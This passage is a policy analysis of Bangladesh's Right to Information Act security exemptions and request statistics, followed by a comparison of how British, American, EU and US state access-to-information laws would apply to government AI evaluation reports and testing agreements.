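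A public interest override does not guarantee release. Bari and Naz also describe a British request for a report on how well London could respond to a terrorist attack. The authorities accepted that the public interest in releasing it was very strong but withheld it because it could have shown terrorists the city's weaknesses. A Bangladeshi officer would very likely have refused the request too, under clause (a), but without having to consider the public's interest in knowing how well prepared the city was.

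Suppose the Japanese arrangements showed that Bangladesh was paying twice what another country had paid for the same radar. If Japan had asked to keep the price confidential, clause (b) could cover it, and the waste of public money would not count in favour of release. Section 32's exception for corruption would not help, because it applies only to the listed bodies. The applicant would have to persuade the Commission that releasing the price could not affect relations with Japan, or hope that the ministry used its discretion to release it anyway.

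### Going to court

Section 29 bars court challenges to the legality of orders or actions under the Act, leaving only the internal appeal and the complaint to the Commission. Murad and Hoque call this contrary to the spirit of the right to information. The version they quote refers to "this Ordinance", so it may come from the 2008 ordinance that the Act replaced, but the Act's wording is just as broad.

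The High Court has nevertheless reviewed the Information Commission's decisions. Article 102 of the constitution lets the court examine whether public bodies have acted lawfully, and an ordinary Act of parliament cannot take that power away. Badiul Alam Majumdar, secretary of the civil-society group Shujan, asked the Election Commission for the accounts that political parties file with it. The Election Commission refused because the parties had not agreed, and the Information Commission upheld the refusal. Majumdar challenged this under Article 102, and the High Court ruled for him in 2016.

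Party accounts are very different from defence papers, so the judgment is little guide to how the court would treat a claim under clause (a). But it establishes that section 29 is not a complete bar. An applicant could ask the court to decide, for example, whether clause (c) covers a jointly written agreement, or whether a refusal without the Commission's approval is valid. Judges can answer these questions of law without seeing any secrets.

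Judges may have more trouble when the dispute is over what a record contains. Section 123 of the Evidence Act gives the head of a department wide power to keep unpublished state records out of evidence, and Murad and Hoque note that the official need not give reasons. The Information Commission is in a stronger position because section 13(4) of the Right to Information Act lets it inspect disputed records regardless of any other law. For example, the Commission could read a list of radars at the ministry of defence even if the ministry insisted that the list was too dangerous to release.

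## What Bangladesh's record of requests and refusals shows

Bangladesh has official figures on information requests for every year from 2010 to 2023, but they show very little about how the Act's security provisions work. The Information Commission does not count requests to the excluded bodies separately, and the grounds for refusal it lists for 2023 do not include national security. The figures show more about ordinary failings. Few people use the Act, and many of those who complain to the Commission say that officers ignored them.

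### Requests and complaints, 2010 to 2023

Authorities report their requests to the Commission once a year, and the Commission adds them up. The totals below come from Information Commission Bangladesh's *Annual Report 2023*, which appears to be the latest.

| Year | Requests | Complaints to the Commission | Complaints taken up for hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25,410 | – | – |
| 2011 | 7,808 | – | – |
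| 2012 | 16,475 | – | – |
| 2013 | 11,727 | – | – |
| 2014 | 8,442 | 807 (2009 to 2014) | 424 (2009 to 2014) |
| 2015 | 6,181 | 336 | 240 |
| 2016 | 6,369 | 539 | 364 |
| 2017 | 8,167 | 530 | 403 |
| 2018 | 8,660 | 732 | 438 |
| 2019 | 12,852 | 630 | 287 |
| 2020 | 9,797 | 290 | 159 |
| 2021 | 7,653 | 463 | 234 |
| 2022 | 18,377 | 791 | 360 |
| 2023 | 8,747 | 686 | 324 |
| Total | 156,665 | 5,804 | 3,233 |

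Shamsul Bari and Ruhi Naz, who called for a public-interest override, wrote in The Daily Star's *Citizens must use RTI Act to its full potential* that people had recently been making about 8,000 requests a year. That is close to the total for a typical year but well below the totals for 2019 and 2022.

In 2011, authorities supplied information for 7,616 requests, refused 88 and had 104 pending, according to the Information Commission of Bangladesh's *Annual Report 2011*. In 2023, they supplied it for 7,950, refused 771 and had 26 pending. The refusal rate rose from about 1% to about 9%. Complaints also became more common, with roughly one for every 87 requests up to 2014 and one for every 17 since.

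Bangladesh has about 170 million people, so it had about five requests per 100,000 people in 2023. Federal agencies in the United States received about 1.2 million requests in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 360 per 100,000 people. Many of those came from people seeking their own immigration files, but even a tenth of the American rate would be about seven times Bangladesh's.

Nepal is a closer comparison. The Business Standard reported that Nepal's information commission received 5,182 appeals during its members' five-year term. Bangladesh's Commission received 2,860 complaints from 2019 to 2023, although Bangladesh has nearly six times as many people. Nepalis therefore took disputes to their commission at about ten times the Bangladeshi rate per person.

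A few offices can shift the national total. In 2011 the Public Service Commission, which recruits civil servants, received 1,831 requests, almost a quarter of that year's total. The district of Cumilla received 1,921 in 2011 but 269 in 2023. Transparency International Bangladesh, an anti-corruption group that the Act covers because it takes foreign grants, may have received the most requests of any organisation in 2023. It received 543, more than any ministry or district.

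The authorities' returns also seem to miss some disputes. They recorded only 250 appeals in 2023, yet the Commission took up 324 complaints, and applicants normally have to appeal before they complain. Seventeen of the 64 districts reported no requests. One was Kishoreganj, although the Commission took up a complaint that year against a rural development office in Pakundia, which is in that district. That office may have reported through its ministry, but a reported zero does not necessarily mean that a district received no requests.

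### What authorities refuse

For 2023, the Commission lists the clauses of section 7 that authorities cited in their refusals but not how often they cited each one. They are (d), (f), (h), (k), (l) and (r), which deal with commercial secrets, law enforcement, privacy, court cases, investigations and legally protected personal information. Clauses (a), (b) and (c), on national security, foreign relations and foreign secrets, are not on the list. Refusals on those grounds may be rare, but some authorities gave no reason, so the list could be incomplete.

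Offices refused many requests for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as an unpaid fee, an unclear request, or not having the information. The Ministry of Primary and Mass Education refused 157 of its 252 requests, and offices in the district of Satkhira refused 131 of 258. Together they account for more than a third of all refusals in the country, and neither seems likely to hold many state secrets.

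The Ministry of Defence received 342 requests in 2023, more than any other ministry, and supplied information for all of them. It charged 1.44 million taka in fees, about 99% of what all ministries charged that year. That is about 4,200 taka a request, compared with less than 7 taka at other ministries. The ministry also oversees the national weather service and the Survey of Bangladesh, which makes maps, and both sell data. Most of the requests were therefore probably for weather records or maps, so they don't show how the ministry would treat a request for an arms contract.

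There are no figures for the excluded bodies because section 32 exempts them from reporting. The Ministry of Home Affairs, which is responsible for the police, refused 15 of the 140 requests it received, but the Commission does not break these figures down by police unit.

Complaints are slightly more informative. The Commission names the institutions in the 324 complaints it took up in 2023, and none of the eight bodies in the Schedule is among them. The closest matches are three complaints about police stations, one about the prison headquarters and one about the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission also explains why it rejected each of the other 362 complaints, and never mentions section 32 or clauses (a) to (c). A complaint about an intelligence agency could still be among the nine it rejected because the organisation was not an authority under the Act.

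### A request for police statistics

The best-documented dispute over a security-related exemption concerns the Digital Security Act of 2018, a law on online offences that critics said the government used against journalists and opponents. A citizen asked the police how many cases they had registered under it each year, and how many people they had arrested and indicted. The police refused at first and again on appeal.

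According to The Daily Star's *Let's not consign our RTI law to cold storage* (2022), the police relied on three clauses of section 7. Clause (f) covers information whose disclosure would obstruct law enforcement or incite an offence. Clause (g) covers danger to public security and interference with a pending trial, and clause (m) covers harm to an investigation, arrest or prosecution. The police could make a security argument without clause (a), because clause (g) covers "public security".

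The Commission heard the complaint on 11 January 2022. The applicant argued that he wanted only official statistics, many of them already public. The Commission agreed with him on 8 March, as Bari and Naz reported in *People's right to know v. Official secrecy* (The Daily Star, 2022).

The result was surely right, because all three clauses depend on the effects of disclosure, and it is hard to see how a yearly total could help a suspect avoid arrest or influence a judge. A list of people the police planned to arrest, by contrast, could have helped suspects escape. The harm test worked here because someone outside the police could ask them to explain the harm.

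The applicant was also lucky that the CID, one of the excluded police units, was not the only body that kept the figures. If it had been, it could probably have ignored his request without citing any clause.

One decision about statistics doesn't show how the Commission would treat a document with real secrets in it. The Commission also wasn't consistently demanding. Bari and Naz reviewed 311 of its decisions from June 2022 to March 2023 for their Daily Star article, *Information Commission’s key role in ensuring right to information*. They found that officers often cited exemptions without explaining why they applied, and that the Commission too often accepted this without giving reasons of its own.

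The Commission has sometimes separated the private part of a record from the rest. In 2023 an applicant asked a state agricultural bank in Dinajpur for the names and mobile numbers of farmers who had borrowed from it. The bank refused on privacy grounds, and the Commission ordered it to release the names without the numbers. Section 9 provides for this kind of partial disclosure, though the published decision gives almost no reasoning.

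### Unanswered requests

In more than 91% of the complaints that Bari and Naz reviewed, applicants said they had received no response to their request or appeal. Many officers replied only when the Commission summoned them. People who receive an answer rarely complain, so the figure does not measure how often officers ignore requests overall.

The official count can omit ignored requests, because an office that does not log a request will not report it. Some officers told the Commission that they had never received the request at issue. Such omissions help to explain how authorities can report supplying information for 91% of requests.

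The Commission's case studies fit this pattern. An applicant in Rajshahi district asked a local projects officer how the department had spent certain development funds. The applicant lodged a complaint and received all the requested information after the summons arrived. The officer's excuse was that the applicant's phone had been switched off. The Commission told the officer to take more care and closed the case.

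In April 2023 Md Shariful Islam Bhuiyan, an applicant in Khagrachhari, asked the roads department for details of five years of projects, Prothom Alo reported. He heard nothing, appealed and won, but the officer then asked him for 68,000 taka without naming an account to pay it into. All the district offices in Bangladesh together charged about 41,000 taka for information that year. In November the Commission ordered the department to provide the information and warned the engineer responsible.

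Officers have little reason to fear such warnings. In about 78% of the decisions that Bari and Naz reviewed, the Commission ordered the officer to supply the information without recording any serious concern. The Commission heard 3,233 complaints up to the end of 2023. From 2011 onwards it took action against 96 officers by its own count, or 81 by Bari and Naz's. On either figure, about 3% of hearings led to a penalty.

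The government's online portal gives a far worse picture than the authorities' returns. In March 2026 The Business Standard published these figures from its dashboard:

| Status on the portal | Requests |
|---|---|
| Answered | 121 |
| In process | 139 |
| Past the legal deadline | 24,487 |
| Cancelled | 18 |
| No status given | 2,908 |
| Total submitted | 27,673 |

The figure of 2,908 is the total minus the sum of the four categories, 24,765; the newspaper did not publish it. The list has no category for refusals, so the missing requests may be the ones that authorities refused. This is only a guess, but they make up about 10.5% of the total, which is not far from the 9% refusal rate for 2023.

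It is also unclear what the portal counts. On its figures, fewer than one request in 200 received an answer, whereas authorities reported answering nine in ten, so the two rates are unlikely to measure the same thing. The Commission launched an online tracking system in 2019 and has introduced it gradually, so the portal may cover only some offices. The published figures also have no start date. Officers may also be answering by post or email without recording the answer online, in which case the portal would still count the request as overdue.

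The Business Standard concluded that only a tiny fraction of applicants had received replies. The dashboard alone is not enough to prove that, but it does show that the government keeps no reliable public record of what happens to requests. A researcher could learn much more by phoning a few hundred of the applicants whose requests the portal marks as overdue.

### Two years without a Commission

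Accounts differ on how the Commission became vacant. The Business Standard reported that the commissioners' terms expired in August 2024, but according to *Nahreen Islam first woman to head Information Commission Bangladesh*, the interim government removed the Commission's chief, Abdul Malek, that September. The interim government left office in February 2026 without appointing replacements. Iftekharuzzaman, the head of Transparency International Bangladesh, called the failure "deeply embarrassing" and accused the interim government of delaying on purpose.

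The elected government was also slow to appoint commissioners. On 9 July it reconstituted the five-member committee that recommends them, according to BSS's *Govt reconstitutes selection committee to recommend Information Commission members* (2026), and it made the appointments on 17 October.

The appointments raise a question of independence. The new chief commissioner, Nahreen Islam Khan, is a geography professor and media commentator who is reputed to be close to the ruling Bangladesh Nationalist Party and has explained the government's position in the media. One of the other commissioners, SAM Mahfuzur Rahman, was the prime minister's speechwriter until his appointment. Both may prove fair, but reviewing a security refusal often requires doubting the government's word, and two of the three commissioners have recently spoken or written on its behalf.

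*Information Commission will be ‘neutral, not pro-govt or pro-people’, says Nahreen Khan* reports that the new chief's 100-day plan for the Commission included hearings on pending complaints, due from 16 November. If people kept complaining at the rate of 2022 and 2023, about 1,500 complaints would have built up. The Commission used to take up a little under half of the complaints it received and hear around 300 a year, so clearing that backlog would take two or three years, even without new cases. The true number could be much smaller, since many people must have seen no point in complaining to an empty office. On 30 November the law minister, Md Asaduzzaman, urged the Commission to settle appeals quickly so that people would not have to spend years in court, Manab Zamin reported.

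It is harder to establish what happened to refusals that needed the Commission's approval. There seems to be no published account of an authority seeking approval during the gap, or releasing a record because nobody could approve a refusal. Most authorities probably refused requests as they had before.

The approval rule may not have mattered much even when the Commission was working. In the case studies from Dinajpur and Rajshahi, the Commission first considered the complaint more than 100 days after receiving it and held the hearing after 120. Both were well past the Act's 75-day limit. At that pace, the Commission could hardly have examined 771 refusals in a year quickly enough for officers to meet their own deadlines.

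Bari and Naz's two columns on the police statistics do not mention prior approval of that refusal either. If the Commission had approved the refusal, its March 2022 decision would have reversed that approval.

The Commission may also read the approval rule narrowly. It rejected one complaint in 2023 with the explanation that clause (t), on cabinet papers, "applies only to Cabinet Division". The approval rule is part of that clause. If the Commission reads the rule the same way, an ordinary ministry needs no approval to refuse a request, and the Act's most unusual safeguard has little practical effect.

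### Why so few people ask

Bari and Naz suggest that the number of requests may be low because people don't know about the Act, are afraid of officials, or worry about the consequences of asking for something sensitive.

Ignorance is only part of the answer. Requests peaked in 2010, when the Act was new and the public had had the least time to learn about it. By the end of 2023 the Commission had trained more than 57,000 officers and others, but requests had fallen to about a third of their 2010 level. Training officials does not necessarily teach citizens how to apply, though, and practical help does seem to produce requests. The Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation, reported that its local partners had helped women in four districts to file 684 requests, equal to nearly 8% of the national total for 2023. Bari and Naz, who work for an organisation that also helps people file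 requests, credit such groups with many of the requests that offices receive.

The evidence for fear comes from individual cases, some of them alarming. In March 2024 the journalist Shafiuzzaman went to a local government office in Nakla, in the north of the country, to request information about the purchase of computers and laptops. By his account, when he asked for a receipt for his application, the head of the office verbally abused him and called a magistrate. The magistrate sentenced him to one month in prison for obstructing government work and six months for insulting a woman. The Commission investigated on its own initiative and recommended disciplinary action against the head of the office, but only four weeks after Shafiuzzaman's visit.

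Other applicants told Bari and Naz that officers had demanded their phone numbers and then used them to make threats. Nobody knows how many people such stories have deterred, because people who don't apply leave no record. Journalists, who have professional reasons to persist, brought 120 of the 324 complaints that the Commission took up in 2023.

Silence from officials probably matters more than either. Someone who waits a month for an answer, appeals, waits again and then has to attend a hearing to get a list of road projects may well not make another request. This would explain a fall in requests after the first year. The official figures for 2011 don't fit this explanation, since authorities reported answering almost everyone, but those figures depend on offices admitting that they had received a request.

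Of the possible explanations, exemptions have the least direct support. Authorities recorded only 771 refusals in 2023, many of them for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The largest groups of complaints that the Commission took up were about development projects and the allocation of funds, which section 7 mostly does not protect. Exemptions could still discourage people from applying. Bari and Naz thought in 2022 that requests on sensitive subjects were increasing and that authorities were claiming more exemptions in response, but the Commission's figures are not detailed enough to check this.

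Request counts are even less useful for assessing the exclusion of the security bodies from the Act. A citizen who knows that the Act does not apply to the DGFI has no reason to send it a request, and the DGFI would not have to report one anyway. The official count would be zero whether nobody cared what the agency did or thousands of people cared but saw no point in asking. A low count is therefore not evidence that the public accepts this secrecy or that the secrecy is harmless.

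The number of requests also doesn't measure what the public gains from them. Bari and Naz mention India, where activists' requests helped expose a scandal over electoral bonds, a scheme for funding political parties. A few requests like those can matter more than several hundred orders for maps. Bari and Naz say most requests in Bangladesh are still about public services and the applicant's own needs, and few concern how the national government makes decisions.

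Better evidence on the security exemptions may already exist. MRDI's *RTI Repository*, a list of documents kept by a Dhaka non-profit organisation, includes a volume of the Commission's decisions for every year from 2011 to 2023, most of them only in Bangla. A researcher could use them to count how often authorities relied on clauses (a), (b) and (c), and how often the Commission agreed. Bari and Naz called for such research in 2022. The count would cover only disputes that reached the Commission, so a researcher would still learn little about the excluded bodies.

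## Public access to government AI evaluations under present law

No British, American or European Union law exempts government AI evaluations as a class from disclosure. Officials who want to withhold one have to find an exemption that applies to it, as Bangladesh's ministry of defence would. But few people seem to have requested these evaluations. Nearly everything the public knows about them comes from what governments chose to publish, and since June 2026 the American government appears to have published less about American models.

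### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but its GOV.UK page now places it in the Cabinet Office. The move makes little legal difference, because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers every government department. It may matter in practice, since DSIT could still hold older test records. Anyone in the world can make a request, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer.

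Five sections of the Act are the likeliest grounds for refusing to release an evaluation report.

| Section | What it covers | Must the department show harm? | Public-interest test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about listed security bodies | No | No |
| 24 | Other information, where national security requires secrecy | Yes, in effect | Yes |
| 27(1) | Information that could damage foreign relations | Yes | Yes |
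| 27(2) | Confidential information from another state or an international organisation | No | Yes |
| 41 | Information from someone else, given in confidence | Usually | Only through the law of confidence |
| 43(1) | Trade secrets | No | Yes |
| 43(2) | Information that could damage commercial interests | Yes | Yes |

Section 23 leaves an applicant the fewest grounds for challenge. It covers information that a listed body supplied, "directly or indirectly", and information that "relates to" such a body. The list includes MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the special forces and the National Crime Agency.

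AISI is not on section 23's list of security bodies, but the section can still apply to its records. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on hacking, is part of GCHQ. If its staff designed the practice network for a cyber test, their design is exempt even if it contains nothing dangerous. A model's scores on that network might be exempt too, because they arguably relate to the centre's work and British tribunals have read "relates to" broadly. The same model's chemistry scores should not be exempt unless a security body also helped with the chemistry tests. In Bangladesh, by contrast, an excluded agency's report loses the protection of section 32 once a copy reaches a ministry.

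Where no security body is involved, the department can rely on section 24, which applies if secrecy is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the Act, takes "required" to mean reasonably necessary. AISI could probably use the section to withhold a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, but it would have more trouble withholding a sentence recording that the safeguards failed. Even if the section applied, the public-interest test could require release.

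An applicant may never learn whether section 23 or section 24 applied, because departments can cite them as alternatives to avoid revealing whether a security body took part. Departments can also decline to confirm that they hold a record if the confirmation would reveal this.

Section 27 matters because AISI works with its American counterpart. If the Americans sent AISI their half of a joint test in confidence, section 27(2) would cover it, much as clause (c) of Bangladesh's section 7 would. Unlike a Bangladeshi authority, the British department would still have to weigh the public interest. AISI's own half would be exempt only if releasing it would be likely to damage relations with the United States.

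Developers will probably care most about sections 41 and 43. Section 41 applies only to information that the department obtained from someone else, so it fits a developer's technical notes much better than the scores AISI measured itself. It may not cover the testing agreement either. In a 2006 case about an agreement between Derry City Council and the airline Ryanair, a tribunal held that a contract the two sides had negotiated was not information that one had obtained from the other. To keep such an agreement secret, a developer would have to rely on section 43 and explain how its release would hurt business.

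Section 22A, a less obvious exemption, protects material from a continuing research programme that is due to lead to publication, if early release would harm the programme. AISI could rely on it while finishing a paper, but it would be a weak reason to withhold a report that nobody intended to publish.

An applicant who loses an internal review can go to the ICO, which can read the disputed record, and then to a tribunal. A minister can bypass part of this process by signing a certificate that section 23 or 24 applies. The ICO has to accept the certificate, but the applicant can challenge it before the tribunal.

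### ARIA, the British agency outside the Act

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament set up to fund ambitious science, does not have to answer freedom-of-information requests. The Freedom of Information Act covers the bodies it lists, and the government chose not to add ARIA. ARIA has funded AI safety research through a programme called Safeguarded AI, so it could plausibly commission tests of AI models one day.

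British ministers defended ARIA's exemption from freedom-of-information requests less on security grounds than by arguing that answering requests would burden a small agency that needed to move fast. The Campaign for Freedom of Information and others objected, and critics pointed out that DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer requests.

ARIA's exclusion has nearly the same effect as Bangladesh's Schedule, since ARIA can ignore a request whether it is for an unclassified test report, a travel bill or a grant agreement. It is worse for the applicant in one way, because it has no exception for corruption. But the exclusion covers only requests made to ARIA. If ARIA sent a test report to DSIT, anyone could ask DSIT for its copy, and DSIT would need an exemption to refuse.

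### The United States

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers CAISI, the American AI testing centre, and anyone may request records under it. Four of the Act's nine exemptions could apply to an evaluation report.

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, an official may classify information only if they expect that disclosure could damage national security and can describe the damage. The order forbids classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

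Classification has become much more relevant to AI since President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for sharing them with the public.

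Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the NSA's statute is unusually broad. Passed in 1959, it shields information about the agency's activities, and courts have not required the NSA to show that disclosure would do harm. If the NSA runs the benchmarking, a FOIA request is unlikely to obtain the results, even if they are unclassified. The 1959 law is the nearest American equivalent to section 23 of the British Act.

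NIST says the centre works with the Department of Defense and the intelligence community to develop evaluation methods and conduct evaluations. In Britain, such involvement could be enough to exempt part of a report, but an agency in the United States would still have to show that the passage was classified or covered by a particular statute.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Before that ruling, agencies often had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

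Exemption 5 covers internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including drafts and advice that officials prepared before making a decision. It could cover a memo on whether a model was too dangerous to release. It is less likely to cover raw scores, because agencies normally have to release facts that they can separate from opinion. A finished evaluation that a superior decided not to publish is harder to classify. Officials might call it a draft because nobody gave final approval, so the decision to suppress it would become a reason to keep it secret.

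To withhold information under most FOIA exemptions, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects. FOIA requires partial disclosure too, but it has no general public-interest override.

A dissatisfied applicant appeals within the agency and can then sue. The judge decides the matter afresh, can read the record in private, and can make the agency list each document it withheld and the reason. This review is strong in law, but in classification cases judges usually defer to officials' predictions of harm.

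### What the testing agreements change

The centre's three voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed in May 2026, cover testing and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Executive Order 14409 adds a separate voluntary route for covered frontier models. Developers can provide access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements", among other conditions.

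An agency cannot escape its duties under FOIA by agreeing in a contract to keep test results secret. But a promise of confidentiality helps a developer meet the Supreme Court's test under Exemption 4, at least for information the developer supplied. Officials also have a practical reason to side with the developer, because it could refuse access next time.

The centre's own findings are harder to classify. A score that government staff measured is not information obtained from a company, unless it reveals a secret that the company gave them. Whether such a score can be withheld could depend on the form of the agreement with the company. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), federal law lets an agency protect results of the joint work from disclosure for up to five years if they would have been confidential business information had they come from the company. NIST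 lists an agreement of this kind between the centre and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. If the agreements with the large developers take the same form, the test results for their models could be withheld until the models are obsolete.

The agreements themselves would settle this, and they are a good subject for a FOIA request because terms on who may publish, and when, are hard to describe as trade secrets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in May the Department of Commerce removed, without explanation, a section of its website detailing the three agreements.

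### The European Union

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access law, covers its documents. EU citizens and people or companies based in the EU have a right to apply. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, and another 15 if the applicant asks it to reconsider. After that the applicant can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations do not bind the Commission.

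Under article 4(1) of the regulation, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations. It has to identify the harm but does not weigh it against the public interest, and the courts give it wide latitude. Article 4(2) protects commercial interests and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". The public interest could therefore justify releasing a page on business secrets but not a page on weapons in the same document. Article 9 also bars the Commission from releasing documents with high security classifications without the consent of the body that produced them.

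Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power under article 92 of the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, either itself or through independent experts. Article 78 requires it to respect the confidentiality of information it obtains under the Act. The protected interests include trade secrets, source code, the effectiveness of audits and national security.

Article 78 of the AI Act does not seem to make everything in an evaluation file secret, though developers may argue that it does. It requires officials to keep confidential the information they obtain, which describes a developer's documents better than the AI Office's own conclusions, and the AI Act leaves Regulation 1049/2001 in force. However, EU courts have accepted general presumptions of secrecy for some kinds of investigation file, which spare the Commission from examining each document. No court seems to have decided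 whether such a presumption applies to AI evaluations.

An EU ruling on clinical trial reports is a precedent that favours applicants. The drug company PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical trial report the company had submitted to get a drug approved. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the company. It found that such reports were not generally presumed confidential and that the company had not shown specifically how disclosing particular passages would harm it. A report on an AI model's safety resembles a report on a drug's safety, but the AI report could also help readers attack computer networks, a risk that trial reports don't carry.

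### Reports filed with American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly concern developers' own tests, which the states do not commission. But when a company files a report with a state agency, the report becomes a government record, and public-records law would ordinarily apply to it.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law exempts both kinds of document, as a class, from the California Public Records Act. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents, without identifying details.

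The public therefore gets only what the company chooses to say about models already released, and nothing directly from the file on unreleased ones. One argument for this is that companies may report incidents more frankly if the reports stay private. SB 53 is stricter about the published documents. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Few security exemptions in public-access law require as much of the body withholding the information.

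The extent of public access to what companies file under New York's RAISE Act is less clear. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it after first passing it, so an applicant should check the final text for a confidentiality clause. Without one, the state's Freedom of Information Law would apply. That law exempts business information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury, information that could endanger someone's life or safety, and information that would jeopardise computer security. An agency would have to justify any exemption it relied on with the facts of the case.

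Congress could still override both state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has sections on the federal testing centre and on transparency in frontier AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also create a voluntary federal testing programme and block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years. If that block took effect before the end of 2027, New York's filings might never become significant.

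### The federal bills and the White House accord

Three newer federal proposals would go further than the June draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

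The regulator would be part of the Commerce Department, so FOIA would cover its records unless the final law included its own confidentiality clause. Compulsory testing might also weaken the case for secrecy, because the government has less need to promise confidentiality to a company that cannot threaten to withhold its model. The MONITOR Act would require formal approval before a model's release, and a FOIA requester could ask for the reasons for that approval. Those reasons are harder to withhold as internal deliberation once an agency has adopted them.

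The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for audits but apparently does not give the public access to them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

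The companies agreed dates for these steps in December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. They promised to announce only the process for putting the controls in place. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

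An audit report that stays inside a company is not a government record, so no one can use FOIA to get it. If the company gave the White House's task force a copy, access would depend on which office kept it, since FOIA does not cover the president's closest advisers. Even an agency subject to FOIA would probably invoke Exemption 4 to withhold the report. A government that relies on private audits instead of its own tests therefore puts most of the evidence outside public-access law without amending that law.

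### Actual requests and refusals

Web searches in December 2026 found British government responses to information requests, ICO decisions, tribunal judgments and requests posted by American campaigners, but no request for a complete AI evaluation report, and no refusal of or ruling on such a request. Such requests may well exist, since departments publish only some of their responses and many applicants never publish theirs.

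The closest example of a request for government AI evaluations is a set of requests that Protect Democracy, an American non-profit group, sent on 7 August 2026 to the Department of Commerce and the White House offices for science policy and cybersecurity. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the full text of the White House's unreleased framework for reviewing frontier models, and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. Three further items concerned GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and no item in the requests asked for test results.

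The group cited the Department of Commerce's handling of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as its reason for wanting to know. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to both models within 90 minutes. It later restored access to Mythos 5 for partners it did not name, and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Outsiders could not check the criteria behind any of these decisions.

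The request for the framework looks strong. The government wrote the text, so Exemption 4 is a poor fit, and the policy is finished, so officials would struggle to withhold it as a draft. If they showed the text to companies whose staff had no security clearance, they would also struggle to claim it was classified. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had not seen the details before a briefing that August, and that the White House would not comment on plans to release it.

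FOIA's ordinary deadline of 20 working days would have expired around 4 September, although agencies often miss it and can extend it. Five days later the framework was still secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, urged the president by letter to publish it. The groups accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold "some portions", which amounts to an argument for partial disclosure. There seems to be no public account of how the agencies answered Protect Democracy.

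Britain has published at least one freedom-of-information response about its AI institute, and it concerned a conference. In September 2024 someone asked about the guest list, budget and use of public money for an event that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, was planning in San Francisco. DSIT's *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024) records that the department replied in a week and released part of the information. That was quick, especially compared with the Bangladeshi roads department, but a response about a conference tells us little about how DSIT would treat a request for a test report.

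The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), dated 11 November 2025, dealt with a request to DSIT for information connected with the 2024 general election. DSIT initially withheld information under two of the request's three parts, citing section 24(1), on national security. The ICO did not uphold the complaint, but during the investigation DSIT released everything in one of those parts and some material in the other, according to the summary in the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

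Other British departments have been less forthcoming. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, a tribunal case about the Home Office, the applicant had asked for all the reports of a unit called the EAU. In July 2024 the Home Office cited six sections of the Act, including 24 and 27, and refused to disclose anything, even the reports' titles. Its internal review took more than six months and reached the same result, and the ICO accepted that section 24(1) applied. An applicant who cannot get a list of titles cannot narrow a request to the harmless reports. A department that treated AISI's unpublished tests the same way could hide how many there were.

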